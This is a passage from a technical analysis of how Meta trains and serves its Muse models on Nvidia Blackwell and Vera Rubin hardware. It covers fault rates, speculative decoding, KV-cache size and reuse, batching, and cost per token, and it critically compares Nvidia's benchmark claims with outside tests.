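| Reported for mid-2025 | about 200 | nearly 1,000 |
| Muse Wonder runs | about 47,000 | 4.1 |
| After later fixes | more than 54,000 | less than 3.6 |
| Reported target | 96,000 | 2 |

The mid-2025 figure of a thousand interruptions a day is hard to take literally, because that would be one every 86 seconds, and a large job could hardly restart before the next one. It may instead count individual faults, or stops across many jobs, so it isn't good evidence that Meta made the same kind of job 250 times as reliable.

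Llama 3, an earlier Meta model, is a better comparison. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is at most about 51,000 GPU-hours per interruption, slightly more than in the Muse Wonder runs. Meta therefore seems to have made its Blackwell racks about as reliable as its older, simpler servers. It still gains from the change, because a Blackwell GPU does more training per hour than an H100.

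Pretraining lost less than 15% of its time. If interruptions had caused the entire loss, each would have wasted up to 7,000 GPU-hours (15% of the 47,000 between interruptions), or about 53 minutes for a job with 8,000 GPUs. The same calculation gives up to 35 minutes for reinforcement learning. Actual recoveries were probably shorter, because slow servers and checkpoints also take time. If each interruption still wasted 7,000 GPU-hours and Meta met its target of two interruptions a day, the loss in pretraining would fall to about 7%.

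Larger jobs will need better reliability or better ways to continue after a fault. At 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, a job with 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 32 minutes. Lee and colleagues write that the million GPUs planned for Prometheus will function "in lockstep", but a single job on all of them would be interrupted about every three minutes. Meta could not restart the whole job each time, so it would have to remove only the affected copy.

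### What Meta has said about Vera Rubin at Prometheus

Lee and colleagues write that a third hardware platform, based on the Vera Rubin NVL72, is "arriving soon" at Prometheus. The October agreement doesn't specify where the new systems will go. The first racks at Prometheus may come from Meta's February agreement with Nvidia, which already included Vera Rubin clusters, rather than from the expansion announced in October.

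Meta released Muse Wonder a week before the article appeared, so it must have trained the model on older hardware. The next large Muse model is the first that could use Vera Rubin for much of its training. Lee and colleagues say Meta is expanding Prometheus with its next frontier models in mind. This plan makes such use likely but doesn't commit Meta to training a particular model on the new racks.

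Nvidia promises "seamless transitions" because its racks share the same power, cooling and mechanical envelopes. That could help with installation, although a Vera Rubin rack draws more power than a Blackwell rack and Meta's Catalina system doesn't follow Nvidia's standard layout. Rack compatibility doesn't make the training software ready for a new chip.

### What a new generation of hardware requires

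Meta has described most of the work such a move involves, but only for earlier hardware or for models other than Muse. The claim that the Muse models will need the same work on Vera Rubin is an inference.

**Fault tracing** has to start again because a new rack has new links, memory and firmware, and may fail in different ways. *From Detection to Recovery* found that NVLink errors were the most common fault on a cluster of 504 Blackwell GPUs, at 29% of the total. In a much larger ByteDance cluster, memory errors were the most common fault and NVLink errors made up only 1.7%. The comparison is weak because the Blackwell percentage is based on five errors in 55 days, but it suggests that engineers can't rely on an old list of likely faults. Meta may therefore see more interruptions on its first Vera Rubin racks than on the Blackwell racks it has already spent time fixing.

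**Recompiling and retuning** apply to kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the GPU. Nvidia's tools can translate some existing code for a new chip, but the fastest kernels usually depend on features specific to one generation. Engineers also have to reconsider how they split a model across GPUs, because memory bandwidth has grown more than link bandwidth since the GB300. A split that worked well on the old rack may leave the new GPUs waiting for data from one another. If Meta adopts Nvidia's standard layout in place of Catalina's, each CPU will also have to serve two GPUs instead of one.

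Meta (2026) doubled its advertising model's training efficiency to between 20% and 25% of the GPUs' theoretical maximum, while increasing total training computation fourfold in 12 months. It redesigned the kernels, number formats, networking, memory use and division of work together. Advertising models differ from language models, so the percentages don't carry over to Muse, but they show why goodput isn't enough to judge a cluster. A job can make progress 90% of the time and still use only a quarter of the GPUs' maximum speed during that time. The joint optimization that Nvidia and Meta announced in October could help with this tuning during the move.

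Accuracy checks matter most if Meta trains in a short number format such as NVFP4, because training changes each weight by tiny amounts, which rounding can erase. Suppose a weight is stored as 2, the next available value is 3, and each step should add 0.01. The chip rounds 2.01 back to 2 every time, so after 100 steps the weight is still 2 instead of 3.

Developers usually avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights for the updates and using the short format only for the large multiplications. Smaller errors can still build up over a long run. Developers can check for them by training a small model twice on the same data, once in each format, and comparing the results before trying a larger model. Meta has a strong reason to do this work, because Rubin's advantage over the GB300 is much larger in short formats than in 16-bit ones.

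**Mixing chip generations** will probably be necessary at Prometheus, at least across the cluster as a whole, because Meta is adding Vera Rubin racks to a site full of Blackwell racks. Meta (2025) told a conference that shortages and costs can push training onto mixed hardware, which then requires attention to accuracy, speed and reliability. Nvidia engineers also count hardware differences among the main difficulties of running very large clusters (Hoffman and Smith, 2026, *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*).

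When a single job uses both kinds of GPU, the main problem is that the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Suppose a job runs on 4,000 GB300 GPUs and 4,000 Rubin GPUs, and each Rubin GPU is twice as fast. If every GPU gets the same number of examples, the Rubin GPUs are idle half the time and the job runs no faster than it would on 8,000 GB300 GPUs. If each Rubin GPU gets twice as many examples, the job runs as fast as it would on 12,000 GB300 GPUs. The software then has to weight each GPU's results correctly and redistribute the examples whenever a copy of the model drops out.

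Meta could avoid much of this by using each generation for different jobs. In reinforcement learning, for example, Blackwell GPUs could generate attempts at tasks while Rubin GPUs update the weights. The two groups wouldn't need to synchronize at every step, but Meta would have to check that both kinds of chip calculate nearly the same probabilities for the same text. Otherwise the updates would be based on attempts by a slightly different model.

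## How software can make Muse answer faster on the same chips

The companies promise faster inference but don't explain how. NVIDIA mentions only "optimizations across workflows", and Meta's February description of the joint work on its "core workloads" was just as general. But the main methods for speeding up inference are well known, and Meta has documented some of them for its Muse models.

Muse Glimmer is the best documented of the Muse models because anyone can download and time it. Meta has released four-bit versions of Glimmer and a small model that drafts text for it. Spark and Wonder run only on Meta's servers. Their price lists strongly suggest that Meta reuses the KV cache, and Meta has explained how it trained Spark to reason in fewer tokens. Evidence for the other methods comes from Meta's serving systems in general or from its older Llama models.

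The speeds in the table come from LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer*. LMSYS develops SGLang, open software that schedules users' requests on GPUs. The B300 is a data-centre GPU much like those in the GB300 rack. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card, the RTX 5090 a gaming card and the DGX Spark a small desktop computer. DFlash is the drafting method.

| Muse Glimmer, tokens a second | One user | One user, DFlash | Eight users in total | Eight users, DFlash |
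|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, 16-bit | 92 | 309 | 721 | 1,261 |
| B300, NVFP4 | 84 | 290 | 841 | 1,295 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 16-bit | 26 | 108 | 200 | 833 |
| RTX PRO 6000, NVFP4 | 58 | 214 | 451 | 1,403 |
| RTX 5090, NVFP4 | 64 | 236 | 501 | 1,452 |
| DGX Spark, 16-bit | 4.4 | 19 | 35 | 134 |
| DGX Spark, NVFP4 | 12 | 36 | 92 | 301 |

Wonder is larger than Glimmer and has to serve many people at once, so it may not gain as much speed as a small open model does on consumer hardware.

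### Four-bit weights

Glimmer's 29.6 billion parameters take about 59 GB in a 16-bit format and 18 GB in NVFP4. Since decode speed usually depends on how fast the GPU can read the weights, the smaller version should be up to three times as fast. It was 2.8 times as fast for one user on the DGX Spark and 2.3 times as fast on the RTX PRO 6000.

On the B300, NVFP4 made a single user's output slightly slower than 16-bit weights did. The chip can read 8 TB/s, so 18 GB of four-bit weights would allow about 440 tokens a second, but LMSYS measured 84. With 16-bit weights, the B300 reached nearly two thirds of its theoretical limit. NVFP4 probably fell so far short because LMSYS tuned its NVFP4 software for consumer and workstation cards, so the B300 spent most of its time on something other than reading weights. If so, better software could make the four-bit version several times faster on the same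 chip. Engineers from Meta and Nvidia could close this kind of gap together.

Compressing a model can make it less accurate. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a 20 GB version of Glimmer lost 0.2% of its accuracy on average over 15 benchmarks, and a 17 GB version lost 1%. Both versions use about four bits per weight, but in a different format from NVFP4. An average can hide a larger loss on one kind of task, and NVIDIA (2026) warns that compressed versions may show small differences in quality in edge cases.

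### Serving many users at once

Batching many users' requests gives the largest gain in total output. Z Lab, the research group behind DFlash, tested Glimmer on an H200, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. For school maths problems without the use of drafting, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-DFlash2* lists 64 tokens a second for one request, 477 for eight at once and 1,706 for 32. Going from one request to 32 multiplied total output by 27, while each user's speed fell by only a sixth, to 53 tokens a second.

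Those conversations were short. With long histories, as in the earlier example on a Rubin GPU, 40 users raised total output only eightfold.

Batching makes some speed claims easy to misread. In an article about Glimmer, NVIDIA reports more than 20,000 tokens a second for one Blackwell Ultra GPU, but that is the total across many simultaneous requests. A single user on the B300, from the same generation, gets about 90 tokens a second, or 300 with drafting.

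A simple batch wastes capacity when its users need answers of different lengths. If one answer takes 300 tokens and another takes 3,000, the first user's place is empty for 2,700 steps. Continuous batching gives that place to a waiting request as soon as the first answer finishes. ZenML's *Scaling LLM Inference Infrastructure at Meta* (2025) lists continuous batching among the methods Meta uses to serve its Meta AI assistant and smart glasses. Continuous batching would suit Muse because its requests stop and start as the agent waits for websites.

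### Drafting with a small model

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens in one pass. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in parallel. During decode, the GPU's calculating circuits spend most of their time waiting for memory, so checking 16 tokens can take only a little longer than generating one.

Suppose the draft model guesses the next 15 tokens. The first four match what the large model would have written, but the fifth does not. The software keeps the first four, replaces the fifth with the large model's token and discards the rest. The user gets five tokens from one pass of the large model. Even if the first guess is wrong, the pass still produces one correct token.

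Speculative decoding doesn't change the quality of the output. As *DynaDFlash* (2026) explains, when a model always writes its most likely token, the software accepts a guess only if it matches that token, so the text is the same as without drafting. Models often choose at random among likely tokens instead, which requires a different rule. Suppose the draft model proposes a certain airline 60% of the time, but the large model would name it only 30% of the time. The software then accepts that guess half the time, so the airline appears in the correct 30% of cases (60% × 50%). After a rejection, the software picks from the tokens that the draft model proposes less often than the large model would.

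Chen, Liang and Liu (2026), in *DFlash*, express the average time per token as:

(drafting time + checking time) ÷ tokens gained per cycle

Many draft models generate their guesses one at a time, so longer drafts take longer. Developers keep this time short by making the draft model very simple, which makes its guesses worse. DFlash fills in a whole block of blank positions in one pass. Its drafting time hardly grows with block length, so it can use a better draft model with about five layers instead of one. LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) points out that GPUs also handle this parallel work better.

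DFlash also gives the draft model some of the large model's internal results, which contain information about the tokens likely to come next. For Glimmer, these results come from five of its 52 layers. Chen and colleagues' draft model made decoding only two to three times as fast without them. Adding them made decoding about six times as fast on some tests of Qwen3-8B, an open model smaller than Glimmer, while an older method, EAGLE-3, made it about twice as fast.

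The gains on Glimmer are smaller. Meta measured a speedup of 3.1 times on an RTX 5090, but only 1.5 and 1.8 times on two Apple laptops. The draft model takes up another 1.6 GB of memory in compressed form, or 5 GB at 16-bit precision.

For a service like Muse, the more important question is what happens when many people share a GPU. Z Lab's tests of Meta's draft model on the H200 show the gain almost disappearing:

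| Type of task | Tokens gained per cycle | Speedup, 1 request | 8 requests | 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 5.43 | 3.88× | 3.30× | 1.37× |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 4.11 | 3.23× | 2.84× | 1.21× |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 3.52 | 2.57× | 2.29× | 0.97× |

Dividing the tokens gained per cycle by the speedup gives the approximate length of a cycle in ordinary decode steps. For the maths problems, a cycle takes as long as 1.4 steps with one request (5.43 ÷ 3.88) and four steps with 32 requests. With 32 requests, the large model checks 32 × 16 = 512 tokens in each pass, and the circuits are no longer idle. The H200 can do about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second and read 4.8 TB/s, so calculation becomes the limit at about 200 tokens. Eight requests, with 128 tokens, are below that threshold.

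The same estimate for a Rubin GPU with NVFP4 weights was about 510 tokens, or 32 users with blocks of 16. Meta would therefore gain most from drafting when its GPUs are lightly loaded, or when it runs small batches to give subscribers faster answers. It could draft fewer tokens at busy times.

Drafting may be more useful for Muse than it was in these tests because Muse's histories are long. In a long conversation, reading the user's KV cache takes up much of the decode time, and the large model can check 16 tokens for that user with a single read of the cache.

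Better draft models help too. With 32 requests, DFlash 2, a further-trained version of Meta's draft model, was 1.15 to 1.68 times as fast as ordinary decoding. Other researchers are trying to reduce the GPU time spent on checking. *DScale* (2026) measured DFlash with 16 simultaneous requests on an older Nvidia GPU and found that checking took 83% of the GPU's working time and drafting only 11%.

The type of text also matters, because the draft model guesses predictable text more easily. Hugging Face found that Glimmer's draft model worked especially well on structured text such as code. An agent's instructions to its browser are also structured, so Muse might do better than the conversation test suggests. Meta has not made public whether it uses drafting for Spark or Wonder, but it has used it for Llama.

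### How large the KV cache gets

The size of a model's KV cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the keys and the values. Each layer has several heads, which capture different relationships between tokens. The head size is how many numbers each head stores for a key or a value.

Take an invented model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and one byte per number. Each token adds 122,880 bytes to the cache. At 1,048,576 tokens, the total is:

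2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 1 × 1,048,576 ≈ 129 billion bytes, or 129 GB

Muse Wonder can handle exactly that many tokens at once, according to *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Its numbers of layers and heads are not public, so its cache could be much larger or smaller than the one in the example. In the example, one full conversation takes up 45% of a Rubin GPU's memory. The GPU would need 6.7 milliseconds to read the cache for each new token, which limits that user to about 150 tokens a second, not counting the time needed to read the weights.

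Meta has published the corresponding numbers for Glimmer, which has 52 layers and 32 heads that search the earlier text, with a head size of 128. If each head had its own keys and values, a conversation of 131,072 tokens would need 112 GB at two bytes per number. Glimmer's design reduces this to 7 GB by having 16 heads share each set, which leaves only two key-value heads.

The second saving comes from Glimmer's mixed attention pattern. In each group of four layers, three attend only to the last 2,048 tokens and the fourth attends to the whole conversation. The 39 short-range layers can discard older entries, so they need only about 0.08 GB in total, while the 13 long-range layers need 1.74 GB. Together they take up 1.8 GB, about a sixtieth of the original 112 GB.

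The same pattern would reduce the invented model's cache from 129 GB to about 32 GB. But only a quarter of the layers can directly access distant text, such as a hotel preference the user mentioned an hour ago. A developer also has to choose the pattern before training. Software can still shrink the cache of a finished model like Wonder by using fewer bits per number, though this may reduce accuracy.

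### Reusing the cache

Reusing the cache saves 92% of the reading in the Lisbon search. No other method in this section removes as much work from prefill.

Meta's prices are good evidence that it does this for Spark and Wonder. Meta's *Muse Spark* lists Spark 1.3 at $1.25 per million new input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones. Wonder's prices are $4 and $0.20, a 95% discount that Meta could hardly afford if its GPUs had to read the text again each time. These prices apply to outside developers, but the Muse agent resends its history in the same way, so Meta has good reason to use the method there too.

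The GPUs can reuse cached keys and values only up to the first change in the text, because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. If Muse's harness wrote the current time on the first line of every request, the GPUs would have to reprocess the entire history at each call. The harness should therefore put fixed instructions first and changing information last. Replacing old messages with a summary saves memory, but the GPUs then have to reprocess everything after the summary.

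The system must also send each request to a GPU that has the right cache or can fetch it quickly. While the agent waits for a website or for the user's approval, the system can move the cache to cheaper storage outside the GPU. If the user takes a day to approve a hotel, storing the cache may cost more than processing the text again.

### Separate GPUs for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode slow each other down when they share a GPU. In the earlier example with 40 users on one Rubin GPU, each decode step takes 13 milliseconds and reading a new web page takes 20. Whenever a page arrives for one user, the other 39 wait longer for their next token. If every user needs a new page every 300 tokens of output, the GPU spends about 0.8 seconds reading pages (40 × 20 milliseconds) for every 3.9 seconds of writing (300 × 13 milliseconds). Software can split each page into smaller pieces and mix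 them with the decode steps, which shortens each pause but doesn't reduce the total work.

The alternative is to use one group of GPUs for prefill and another for decode. The first group reads the input and sends the KV cache to the second, which writes the output without interruptions. An operator can then choose the number of GPUs for each stage and split the model differently in each. Hao AI Lab, a research group at the University of California, San Diego, writes that almost all production software for serving large models now supports some form of this separation.

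PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI programming library, reports that Meta's internal inference system already separates the two stages for large-scale traffic. This suggests that the Muse models probably run this way too.

Separating prefill from decode adds network traffic and can make a service slower. daily.dev's *Prefill is compute bound, decode is memory bound* cites throughput gains of two to six times at Perplexity, Meta and LinkedIn, and names Nvidia's Dynamo among the programs that support the method. But it advises against separation when prompts are short, the network is slow, there are fewer than 16 GPUs, or a cache already covers most of the input. Meta has enough GPUs, but in tasks like the Lisbon search, the cache does cover most of the input.

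The prefill GPUs need the old cache to read a new page because the model compares new tokens with earlier ones. If they haven't kept a copy, the system has to send them one. Sending a 5 GB cache takes about three milliseconds at 1.5 TB/s, half the listed NVLink speed in a Vera Rubin rack. Over a 100 GB/s network link, it takes 50 milliseconds, more than twice as long as reading the page. Using separate GPUs for prefill should therefore work best for Muse within a rack, or when a user gives the agent a long new document.

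Running prefill and decode on separate hardware could also help Meta use different generations of chips together. Meta's *Scaling LLM Inference* suggests running prefill on hardware with more computing power and decode on hardware with more memory bandwidth. Of the three racks Meta has or expects, the GB200 has the least FP4 compute relative to its bandwidth, so it would be the natural choice for decode if Meta kept it alongside newer racks.

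### Splitting a model across a rack

There are different ways to divide a large model among GPUs, and large services often combine them:

| Method | What each GPU holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | The GPUs exchange results in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of whole layers | Each token still passes through the groups in turn |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Popular experts can overload their GPUs |
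| Context parallelism | Part of a long conversation | The GPUs combine results from all the parts |
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model | Each copy takes up memory |

The earlier limit of about 1,540 tokens a second (0.65 milliseconds per token) for the invented 50 GB model on four Rubin GPUs assumed tensor parallelism with no time lost exchanging results. If the model has 60 layers and the GPUs exchange results twice in each, every token needs 120 exchanges. At an assumed five microseconds each, the exchanges add 0.6 milliseconds per token and cut the speed to 800 tokens a second. Eight GPUs would raise it to only about 1,080, because they halve the reading time but not the delay from the exchanges.

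Better software can shorten these delays, for example by starting the next calculation while the last results are still in transit. Nvidia could help a lot because it designs both the GPUs and the links between them.

Context parallelism helps most with very long conversations. If eight GPUs share the 129 GB cache from the earlier example, each holds 16 GB and can read it in less than 1 millisecond instead of 6.7. Short conversations wouldn't benefit much, because their caches are small and the GPUs would still have to combine their results.

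The best arrangement depends on the hardware, the model and the users, so Meta can't simply copy its old settings to a new rack. *Optimizing Deployment Configurations for LLM Inference* (2026) describes this problem for Llama, which serves nearly a billion people a month on several types of chip from Nvidia and AMD. Meta's engineers have to choose the hardware, the split and the batching method together while keeping response times within fixed limits. Muse adds a difficulty because the same agent may need to reply quickly to a message and then work in the background for hours, for which slower and cheaper settings would be enough.

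### Training Spark to write less

A model also answers faster if it writes fewer tokens. Muse Spark's reasoning tokens each need a decode step, just as tokens in the answer do. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists a speed of 119 tokens a second for Spark 1.1. At that speed, 1,000 reasoning tokens take more than eight seconds.

Meta trained Spark to solve problems correctly but penalized it for long reasoning. On some tests, including a maths competition called AIME, Spark first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further.

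If each of the 20 calls in the Lisbon search produced 300 tokens, 200 of them for reasoning, halving the reasoning would reduce the total from 6,000 tokens to 4,000 and save about 17 seconds at Spark 1.1's speed. Unlike the saving from drafting, this saving doesn't shrink when many users share a GPU. Shorter reasoning also leaves fewer tokens in the KV cache.

An outside comparison, FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*, reports that Spark used 58 million output tokens on a set of benchmarks, compared with 57 million for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Spark on a test of office tasks, so some of their extra reasoning may have been worth the time.

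Meta's *Build with Muse Spark* tells developers to match the model's reasoning effort to the task, with settings from minimal to extra high. Muse could use little effort to click through a booking form and more to compare complicated fares. For the hardest problems, Meta can also run several agents in parallel, which takes more GPU time but keeps the user's wait about the same.

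## What it costs to run Muse, and how a saving would be measured

Nvidia and Meta want a lower total cost of ownership, which Nvidia links to the joint optimizations, and "maximum performance per watt", which it links to the new hardware. Meta could reach either goal without the other.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a rack. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates what an owner pays per GPU-hour for hardware, data centre and electricity: $1.84 for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. A Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs therefore costs about $257 an hour. If it draws 200 kW and Meta pays an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for $16 of that, or 6%. Halving the energy per token would lower the electricity bill enough to cut the total cost by only 3%, though Meta would also need less cooling and power equipment.

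A discount from Nvidia would lower the total cost of ownership but leave performance per watt unchanged. Running GPUs below full speed can improve performance per watt, because power use usually falls faster than output, but it raises the hardware cost of each token, because Meta has to spread the purchase price of the rack over fewer of them.

Performance per watt matters most where a site can't get more power. If a 100-megawatt data centre doubles its tokens per watt, it can serve twice as much traffic without a bigger grid connection. According to *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), Nvidia also sells power-management technology that fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget.

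### The cost of a million tokens

The basic formula is:

cost per million tokens = hourly system cost ÷ tokens per hour × 1,000,000

Suppose a rack costs $300 an hour and produces 500,000 tokens a second, or 1.8 billion an hour. A million tokens then cost about $0.17. If the next rack costs 1.5 times as much ($450 an hour) and produces three times as many tokens, the cost of a million tokens falls by half, to about $0.08.

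These figures are invented, but the 1.5 is realistic. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs 1.5 times as much per hour as a GB300 GPU and 1.9 times as much as a GB200 GPU. To lower Meta's cost per token, a Rubin GPU therefore has to produce more than 1.5 times as many tokens per hour as a GB300, or more than 1.9 times as many as a GB200.

The same test applies to training. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin trained models up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300 in MLPerf Training v6.1, an industry benchmark round. If Vera Rubin cost 1.5 times as much per hour and trained twice as fast, a training run would cost about a quarter less.

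### How Muse's work changes the result

The cost per token depends heavily on what the GPU is doing. The table uses the earlier hypothetical model, which reads 50 GB of weights for each token, and assumes one Rubin GPU running at its theoretical speed for an estimated $3.57 an hour.

| Invented example, one Rubin GPU | Tokens a second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Writing for one user | 384 | $2.58 |
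| Writing for 40 users with long histories | 3,070 | $0.32 |
| The same 40 users, but the GPU is idle half the time | 1,535 on average | $0.65 |
| Writing for 40 users with short histories | 14,200 | $0.07 |
| Reading new input | about 200,000 | $0.005 |

A user who has a GPU to themselves gets the fastest answers but pays for the whole GPU. Idle time could be a problem for Muse, which has launched only in the United States, where most users sleep at roughly the same time. Meta could fill the idle hours with background tasks or other work.

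Cache hits change the cost of a task more than the cost of a token. In this example, the 20 calls in the Lisbon search would cost about 0.7 cents without a cache, mostly for rereading old text, and 0.24 cents with one, mostly for writing. The cache therefore cuts the cost by nearly two-thirds on the same chip, not counting the cost of storing it.

For the 40 users with long histories, the same method gives $0.51 per million tokens on a GB300 GPU. A GB200 GPU, which has room for only 25 such users, costs $0.45 per million tokens. Rubin's specifications alone would therefore save 37% compared with the GB300 and 28% compared with the GB200. The GB300 has the highest cost per token of the three in this case because it costs more than the GB200 but reads memory no faster.

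The cost per token also depends on which tokens a company counts. In mid-October Meta released Muse Spark Open, a downloadable coding model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026) gives speeds of up to 50,000 tokens a second per GPU and up to 600 per user on the GB300 rack. At $2.36 an hour, 50,000 tokens a second would cost 1.3 cents per million. But the 50,000 figure probably includes input tokens, which are much cheaper to process than output tokens, and a GPU can't reach both maximums at once.

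### Nvidia's claims and the outside tests

Nvidia's largest claim, from August, is up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 and up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia measured this itself with AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark, and published the result before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it. AgentX replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including the pauses while the agent uses other software. More than 95% of the input comes from the cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). The figure for the Lisbon search is 92%, so the benchmark resembles Muse's work in this respect, though its tasks differ.

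CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, ran an earlier test on a pre-production Vera Rubin rack. In October vLLM (2026), which develops open software for running models, published its own AgentX result in a joint post with Nvidia. In November NVIDIA (2026) reported results from MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark for coding and office agents. The table shows how much the test conditions differ.

| Result for Vera Rubin | Compared with | Test model | Speed per user |
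|---|---|---|---|
| 10× output per megawatt (CoreWeave, July) | GB200 with 2025 software | DeepSeek R1 | about 150 tokens a second |
| 2× to 5.4× output per megawatt (Ibarra and colleagues, July) | GB300 in July 2026 | DeepSeek R1 | from under 100 to 300 |
| Up to 30× output per megawatt (Koparkar, August) | GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 160 |
| 7.8× output per GPU (vLLM, October) | GB200 | AgentX workload | equal on both racks |
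| 11× output per kilowatt (NVIDIA, November) | GB300 | Kimi K3 | at least 50 |

The first two rows use the same Rubin measurements. CoreWeave compared the new rack with a GB200 running software from 2025, so its tenfold gain includes about a year of software improvements that the older rack can also use. Ibarra and colleagues instead used their own July 2026 results for the GB300 as the baseline. Rubin's lead was about twofold at up to 100 tokens a second per user, fourfold at around 200 and 5.4-fold at 300, where the GB300 could barely run the model. They had not verified CoreWeave's data.

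Ibarra and colleagues found that the GB200 cost about 1.5 times as much per token as Rubin at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and three times as much at 200 to 250. Even Rubin is less efficient at very high speeds. Going from 300 to 350 tokens a second per user cut its output per megawatt by 27%.

Their cost advantages are slightly smaller than their energy advantages, but Nvidia's 35-fold cost claim is larger than its 30-fold energy claim. Nvidia may have assumed a lower cost per kilowatt of Rubin hardware, or the two maximums may come from different points in the test.

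In the MLPerf Endpoints result for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens a second on 101 kW, while 48 GB300 GPUs produced 2,210 on 60 kW. Between these two runs, Rubin's output was 11 times as high per kilowatt, 28 times as high per GPU and, using Ibarra and colleagues' hourly costs, about 19 times as high per dollar.

The two systems also ran very different workloads. The Rubin GPUs handled 1,024 requests at once, or 32 each, while the GB300 GPUs handled only 48, or one each, and so gained little from batching. At a lower required speed, the GB300 could have served more users, and the gap between the systems might have been much smaller. In its AgentX tests, NVIDIA got about 215 tokens a second per user from Kimi K3 on the GB300, nearly four times the 56 in the MLPerf run. The tests use different sessions and may measure speed differently,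 but the higher AgentX speed suggests that better software could raise the MLPerf baseline.

Rubin was also slower to start answering. One request in ten took more than 4.7 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 2.3 seconds on the GB300. MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, had verified only the GB300 result when Nvidia published both on 16 November.

Vera Rubin also appeared in the older MLPerf Inference benchmark for the first time in version 6.1, according to Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. vLLM reports that it produced up to 3.7 times the GB300's output there on a model that handles images and text. If that figure is per GPU, each token would be about 2.4 times cheaper at 1.5 times the hourly cost.

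None of these tests ran a Muse model on Vera Rubin. InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark suite that includes AgentX, covers both Muse and Vera Rubin, but its published Muse result is for other hardware. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPU chips ran Muse Spark Open at a competitive cost. That model can be downloaded, so anyone with access to a Vera Rubin rack could test it there.

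Its result might not apply to every Muse model. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin to help most with models of several trillion parameters, which benefit from its larger and faster memory. Nvidia reports gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt over the GB300 across three models, the smallest with 35 billion parameters. Wonder could therefore gain more than Ember, but Meta hasn't published the size of either.

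### How Meta could measure a saving

Meta could replay the same Muse sessions on its old and new systems at the same response speed, then divide each system's total cost by the number of tasks it completed correctly. If one system costs 10 cents per attempt and completes 80% of tasks, while another costs 7 cents and completes 50%, the first costs 12.5 cents per completed task and the second costs 14 cents, even though its attempts are cheaper. MLPerf Endpoints guards against this problem by checking the agents' instructions to other software against reference answers and separately testing whether the model can still solve coding tasks.

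"Response speed" also needs a definition. If a model takes two seconds to start and then writes 300 tokens in three seconds, it writes 100 tokens a second but averages only 60 over the whole request. The whole-request average is the better measure for Muse, because the agent starts a new request after every web page.

Meta would have to test the new software on the old racks too. Suppose a task costs 10 cents on an old rack, 6 cents on the same rack with better software, and 4 cents with that software on Vera Rubin. The total saving is 6 cents, of which the new chips account for only 2.

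### What Meta charges

The table gives the list prices that Meta charges outside developers per million tokens, and applies them to the Lisbon search, with 1,017,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens. Meta's own cost of producing tokens is not public. The prices for Wonder and Spark come from *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed*, a price-comparison page, except for Spark's cached price, which comes from Meta's price list. Ember's prices come from Meta.

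| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Search without cache | Search with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $4.19 | $0.65 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | $1.30 | $0.27 |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 | – | $0.50 | $0.10 | – |

Meta's prices are poor evidence of its costs. The price-comparison page also lists a "Contributor" version of Spark 1.3 at $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output, discounts of 92% and 95%. If the two versions are the same model, they should cost Meta about the same to run. The name suggests that Contributor customers give Meta something else in return, perhaps permission to use their data.

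If computing gets cheaper, Meta could lower its prices, keep the savings, or spend them on free use of the agent. Meta pays for most of the agent's tokens because most of Muse's functions are free.

### Cheaper models and agents that use more tokens

Meta could lower the cost of running Muse on its existing chips by giving more of the work to Ember. On Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, Ember's best result cost $0.136 per task. With less reasoning, it cost $0.116 and scored 33.9, while Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.248 for a similar score of 34.3. These costs are based on list prices, so they show what a developer would pay. The tasks are long, since $0.136 buys 272,000 of Ember's output tokens or 1.36 million of its input tokens.

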